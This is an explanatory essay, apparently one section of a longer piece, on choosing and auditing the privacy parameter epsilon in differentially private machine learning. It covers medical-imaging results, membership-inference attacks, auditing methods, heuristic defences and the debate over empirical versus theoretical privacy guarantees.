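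The table shows some of the results. RadImageNet has 1.3 million scans, HAM10000 has 10,000 pictures of skin lesions, and MSD Liver has 131 CT scans. For the first two, performance is a correlation between the predicted and true classes. For MSD Liver, it is the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas. A perfect model would score 100% on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Epsilon | Performance | Limit for worst-case attacker | Success of realistic attack |
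|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | No privacy | 51.7% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 8 | 3.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
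| MSD Liver | 20 | 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| MSD Liver | No privacy | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

The realistic attack reconstructed everything from the unprotected models and nothing from the private ones, even at an epsilon of a trillion. Clipping and a tiny amount of noise stopped it with almost no loss in performance. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent, and the journal version of their paper, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), repeats this conclusion.

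This is a good argument for adding some noise, but a weak one for choosing an epsilon of a trillion. At that value the mathematical guarantee rules out nothing, so the only evidence of protection is that the tested attack failed. The attack's success rate is also zero at every epsilon from 1 upwards, so it can't help a team choose between 8 and a trillion.

The theoretical limits are more useful here. With RadImageNet, reducing epsilon from a trillion to 8 lowers performance by two points and limits even the worst-case attacker to a 0.04% success rate, so there is little reason to accept a larger value. The choice is harder for the two small datasets. At an epsilon of 8, the skin model loses more than a quarter of its performance and the liver model can barely find tumours. The limit on attack success is also much weaker for the liver patients, at 18%, probably in part because a blind guess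 among 131 scans is already right 0.8% of the time.

For a dataset like the skin pictures, a team could justify an epsilon of 20 by assuming the slightly weaker attacker, whose success at that epsilon is limited to 0.8% instead of 22.3%. The team would have to be confident that nobody outside the hospital has the pictures.

With PAC privacy, a team doesn't have to choose between membership inference and reconstruction, because the theorem that Zhu and colleagues use to limit membership inference also limits other inference attacks.

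Ziller and colleagues accept that a smaller epsilon is still necessary when membership in the training set is itself sensitive, as it would be for a model trained only on scans of liver cancer patients.

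## When does a low attack rate mislead?

Ziller and colleagues' realistic attack reconstructed nothing from private models at any epsilon from 1 to a trillion. Although a successful attack proves that a model leaks, a failed one shows only that this particular attack, run this way on these records, didn't work.

### A floor and a ceiling

Every private training procedure has a true epsilon, the smallest value that holds at a given delta, but for a neural network it is usually impossible to calculate. The theoretical epsilon is an upper bound on this value because the proof covers every attack, though the bound may be loose. The empirical epsilon is a lower bound, at the audit's confidence level, because the auditor has tried only some attacks on some records. If the accountant gives 10 and a valid audit gives 3.7, the true value is between them.

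The proven upper bound on epsilon and the lower bound estimated from an attack can both change while the training procedure stays the same. In the example from Abadi and colleagues, a better privacy accounting method lowered the upper bound from 9.34 to 1.26. A better attack raises the lower bound. A wide gap between the two can therefore mean that the proof is loose and the team could safely use less noise, or that the attack is weak and using less noise would be unsafe.

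The true value also depends on what the attacker can see. Even if an attacker who watches every training step comes close to the ceiling, one who has only the finished model may not be able to do as well.

### Five years of better attacks

Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained neural networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 at epsilons from 0.01 to 1,000. They used the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues and the simpler attack of Yeom and colleagues, which uses only the model's error on a record. At an epsilon of 1,000, the better attack had a membership advantage of 0.40, or a success rate of 70%. That rate implies an epsilon of at least 0.8, far below the 1,000 used in training. Jayaraman and Evans warned that their experiments gave only a lower bound and that stronger attacks might exist.

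*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a stronger attack called Merlin, which adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's error rises. Training tends to leave members, the records the model trained on, near a local minimum of the error, so almost any change to them raises it, while a change to a non-member is about as likely to lower the error as to raise it. A second attack, Morgan, combines this test with the error itself and ignores records whose error is extremely low, since a model may predict those well whether or not it trained on them.

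On an unprotected model of shopping records, at most 73% of the people flagged by the attack of Yeom and colleagues were in the training data, compared with 98% for the Morgan attack. A company that had tested its model with only the older attack would have underestimated how confidently an outsider could identify some of its customers. On models trained with differential privacy, Jayaraman and colleagues found that the attacks worked only when epsilon was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

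Later auditors gave the attacker more power. In *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr and colleagues, 2021) and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker chooses the gradient that a canary contributes to training. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024), the attacker can only plant an image and look at the finished model. Modi, Balaji and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), describe the audits in both settings as nearly tight, with empirical epsilons that can come within about 30% of the theoretical ones. At a theoretical epsilon of 10, that would mean an empirical epsilon of roughly 7 or more.

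Loose accounting therefore can't explain most of the gap in general. When a well-placed attacker targets a well-chosen canary, the measured privacy loss is close to the bound proved for DP-SGD. But these audits look for the worst case, and they don't show that an ordinary patient's record in an ordinary model loses nearly as much privacy.

Weak tests can also make a language model look safe, as the older kinds of canary did when Mitchell and colleagues audited Gemma 3.

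### One set of models, four empirical epsilons

How auditors convert an attack's results into an epsilon can matter as much as the attack. According to Modi and colleagues, the nearly tight audits used two shortcuts that raise the estimated epsilon.

The first shortcut is to use the same models to choose the attack's best threshold and to measure its success. Some thresholds do well by luck, so this has the same flaw as Gu and Chen's highest success rate. Nasr and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the practice is "technically not valid" but say it has become common.

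The second is to measure one pair of error rates and assume that the rest of the trade-off curve is Gaussian. This assumption can fail when the attacker sees only the finished model, or when training uses random batches. For example, suppose a record has a 50% chance of entering the only batch. Even an output that shows no trace of the record is at most 2-to-1 evidence that the record wasn't in the dataset, because half the time it would have been left out of the batch anyway. A Gaussian curve puts no limit on how strong this evidence can be.

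Modi and colleagues trained 400 models on MNIST with a theoretical epsilon of 10, half of them with a blank image as the canary. They then calculated the empirical epsilon in several ways.

| Models used to choose the threshold | Trade-off curve | Empirical epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones | Assumed Gaussian | 3.71 |
| A separate half | Assumed Gaussian | 1.58 |
| The same ones | No assumption | 1.07 |
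| A separate half | No assumption | 0.18 |

Only the last value is a formally valid lower bound. It is also the most likely to make a leaky model look safe, because it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 models instead of 400, it rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the least strict value rose only from 3.71 to 4.01. A team that gets 0.18 from a strict audit can't conclude that its model is more private than one with a published value of 3.71 from a less strict audit.

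### The most exposed record

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example of how an average can hide one person's exposure. A "name and shame" procedure announces whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing else. In a test on 10,000 members, this raises the TPR by only 0.01 percentage points. Adding more people to the dataset makes the increase even smaller, but doesn't protect the named person.

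They found the same problem in models trained without privacy protection. They trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured LiRA's success separately for each picture. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was 4% for the dataset as a whole and 99.9% for the most exposed picture. The first figure implies an epsilon of at least 3.7 and the second an epsilon of at least 6.9, before allowing for sampling error. The most exposed pictures included some of people labelled "truck" and one of a boat on land.

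Few teams can train 20,000 models. Aerni and colleagues used 64 models and 500 mislabelled canaries and got almost the same result as for the most exposed picture. Testing the 500 most exposed real pictures together instead gave a TPR of only 63%, because exposure drops quickly after the first few.

### Defences that hide the signal

Because DP-SGD reduces accuracy so much, some researchers have proposed defences with no formal guarantee and use attack tests to show that they work. Aerni and colleagues tested five of these defences on CIFAR-10, tuning each for privacy while keeping accuracy at 88% or more. They adapted the attacks and canaries to each defence.

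The HAMP defence replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order. Standard LiRA relies on those scores, and its TPR was only 2.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. An adapted attack ignores confidence. It submits 18 shifted and mirrored copies of a picture and counts how many the model labels correctly, since a model tends to label such copies more reliably if it has memorised the picture. This nearly tripled the TPR on ordinary pictures. On mislabelled canaries, the TPR reached 28.5% when Modi and colleagues repeated the test.

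SELENA, another of the five, trains several teacher models on different parts of the data. A student model then learns about each picture only from teachers that were not trained on it. SELENA comes with a proof that this reveals nothing about a picture's membership if the attacker queries only that picture, but the proof does not account for similar pictures. If one of two near-identical pictures has a wrong label, a teacher trained on it can pass the wrong label to the student through the other picture. The TPR was 52.7% against mislabelled pictures with such a twin, compared with 13.8% against those without one. It stayed near 50% because the twin was in the training data only half the time.

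A third defence trains its final model only on synthetic images, so this model never sees a private picture. The defence appeared to be one of the most private when tested on ordinary pictures, but on mislabelled canaries the attack's TPR was 72.2%, the second-worst result in the study.

DP-SGD did better than all five other defences, even at epsilons that guarantee almost no privacy. With accuracy of at least 88% and a theoretical epsilon above 3,000, its TPR was a tenth that of HAMP, the best of the five. At 91% accuracy, its epsilon was above 100 million, but other defences of similar accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

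This is good evidence for choosing DP-SGD over the other defences, at least for pictures like these. But an epsilon of 100 million, like the epsilon of a trillion that Ziller and colleagues tested, looks safe only because the attacks failed. Aerni and colleagues used LiRA against DP-SGD because they knew of no better attack for someone who sees only the finished model. At about 92% accuracy, DP-SGD no longer gave reasonable protection either, perhaps because a model can't classify the rarest pictures correctly without memorising similar ones.

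### A filter that brings the audit close to zero

Modi and colleagues propose treating a low empirical epsilon as a design goal in itself. They add a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record by the largest component of its gradient. After every pass over the data, the filter permanently removes the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes, it removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

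The filter doesn't change the theoretical epsilon. Suppose two datasets are identical except that one has an extra patient, and the filter removes the five highest-scoring records from each. If the extra patient is among the five, her dataset keeps one record that the other loses. The two datasets still differ by one record, so the accountant's calculation still applies to the next step. This holds because each score depends only on the record itself and the model, which is already private, and because DP-SGD doesn't depend on the order of the records.

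The table shows the empirical epsilon for models with a theoretical epsilon of 10, calculated with both shortcuts.

| Canary | MNIST, unfiltered | MNIST, filtered | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image unlike the usual variation in the data | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

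Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every case. The CIFAR-10 results are less stable than they appear in the table. With a blank canary and apparently the same settings, the filtered model scored 0, 0.36 and 0.43 in three experiments, while an unfiltered model scored 0.46.

### Did leakage fall, or did the audits miss it?

Modi and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations: the filtered models leak less than the theory allows, or existing audits can't detect what they leak.

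There is some support for the first. A canary that the filter removes early has little effect on the finished model, leaving less for an attacker to find. Modi and colleagues also tried to design an image that the filter would not remove. Their best attempts stayed in the training data for an average of 17 passes out of 100, compared with about 6 for images designed without regard to the filter. But the search was modest, and the resulting canary was easier to hide partly because it was weaker. Without the filter, its empirical epsilon was 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image.

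The second explanation is more plausible for the records that remain. The filter removes records that stand out, and most canaries stand out by design, so the audit mainly tests the people whom the filter has already taken out of the training data. When Modi and colleagues let an attacker set gradients directly and plant 500 copies of a canary just below the cutoff, the empirical epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter. That is about the highest value this kind of audit can give with 200 models on each side, so the attack must have been essentially perfect in both cases. (It doesn't contradict the theoretical epsilon of 10, which covers one record and not a group of 500.)

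In another test, the attacker planted two groups of canaries whose gradients largely cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, which raised the empirical epsilon for the group from 4.43 to 27.26. This attacker has to control the gradients and know the filter's settings, and Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect with planted inputs alone.

Both explanations can be right, for different people. A patient whose record the filter removes early probably gains privacy, while everyone else still has only the theoretical guarantee of epsilon 10.

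The filter also disadvantages minorities, because it removes a larger share of their examples. Modi and colleagues tested it on digits in two colours, one of them rare within each class. When the rare colour made up 0.5% of a class, the filter removed every example of it. At 25%, it removed 3% to 4% of the rare colour and about 1% of the common one. If a hospital used the filter, patients with unusual illnesses might gain privacy because the model stopped learning from them, but it would then be less accurate for later patients like them.

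### Leakage that no design can avoid

For some tasks, provably no defence can remove the leakage while keeping the output sufficiently accurate. Gaucher and colleagues explain robust attacks, which work against any procedure whose output is accurate enough.

Suppose a hospital takes the same 10,000 independent measurements of each of 100 patients and publishes the average of each measurement. An attacker knows the averages for the general population and has one person's measurements. For each measurement, the attacker subtracts the population average from both the published average and the person's value, then multiplies the two differences. The sum of these products is large if the published averages tend to differ from the population averages in the same direction as the person's values.

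If every measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the sum averages about 10,000/100 = 100 for a patient and 0 for an outsider. When the hospital publishes exact averages, the outsider's sum has a standard deviation of about 10, so the attacker can almost always tell patients from outsiders. If the hospital adds noise until each published average is typically off by 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 50, and patients still stand out. To hide them, the errors have to reach about 1, which is as large as the normal variation between people.

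The result holds only when there are more measurements than patients, and it applies to averages, not image classifiers. But if a team publishes very accurate statistics about many features of a few people and its audit finds nothing, the audit is probably flawed.

### More releases and later attacks

Hospitals usually retrain models, release new versions and answer further queries about the same patients. Under differential privacy, the sum of the budgets limits the total privacy loss, even if the hospital designs each model after looking at the earlier ones.

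Low attack rates on separate releases don't guarantee a low rate when the releases are combined, because two releases can be harmless separately and revealing together. Suppose a hospital reports that 231 of its patients have diabetes, and a day later, after one patient has left the database, reports that 230 do. Most attackers would learn almost nothing about her from either number, but someone who sees both and knows that she was the only change learns that she has diabetes. A membership test on each report alone could miss this. A differential privacy analysis would have shown the risk from the start, because an exact count has no finite epsilon.

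An attack's success on one model may not show how well it would work against several models trained on the same data. Jayaraman and Evans tested an attacker who sees five such models, each trained separately with an epsilon of 1,000. For a simple classifier of shopping records, 60.5% of the records the attack flagged on one model were members of the training set, compared with 63% of those it flagged on all five. The gain was much larger for neural networks trained on CIFAR-100, where 82% of the records flagged on all five were members.

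Some other privacy measures can also fail when data releases are combined. A dataset is k-anonymous if every person in it matches at least k − 1 others on identifying details such as age and postcode. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* points out that two k-anonymous versions of the same data can together identify someone uniquely.

Attack rates can also go out of date, because they cover only the attacks known when they were measured. Once a hospital has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and try new attacks on it years later. Differential privacy is robust to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the published model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. An epsilon proved in 2019 therefore also holds against later attacks such as Morgan and LiRA, and against future ones, provided that the proof was right and the code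 did what the proof assumed.

### Is choosing epsilon a special problem?

Some people prefer other ways of measuring privacy because epsilon is hard to choose. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Edwige Cyffers argues that this is a mistake. She says the difficulty comes from privacy itself, since the harm depends on who receives the information and under what conditions, so any rigorous measure would face it too. She compares epsilon to accuracy, which nobody thinks researchers should stop measuring just because most people can't say how accurate a classifier needs to be for a given task.

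She also doubts that intuition is more reliable. Removing names from records once seemed to protect privacy, but Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to identify 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census.

In their guide to synthetic data, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend auditing private synthetic data with attacks before anyone uses or shares it, because the results give a clearer picture of the practical risk than the formal guarantee alone. That picture is still incomplete. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the audit's correlation with memorisation was only −0.13.

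These positions are closer than they sound. Ponomareva and colleagues present audits as a complement to the formal guarantee, which they value because it also covers attacks unknown at the time of release. Cyffers counts research on attacks among the advantages of differential privacy because it helps people understand what an epsilon means in practice, but she objects to using attack tests in place of the guarantee.

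Her paper also warns of a problem that applies to Modi and colleagues' proposal. She cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and complains that researchers use flattering accounting to get small theoretical epsilons. An empirical epsilon is even easier to game, because a designer can lower it by hiding the signal that current attacks use, as HAMP did. Modi and colleagues accept that their target will change as attacks improve, and hope that competition between designers and auditors will improve both.

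Cyffers is right that attack rates don't remove the need for judgement. A team that limits the TPR still has to decide what the limit should be, at which FPR, for which patients and against which attacker. Her claim that the field already has enough guidance on setting epsilon is less convincing, because the tiers in *How to DP-fy ML*, for example, rest partly on accuracy and precedent.
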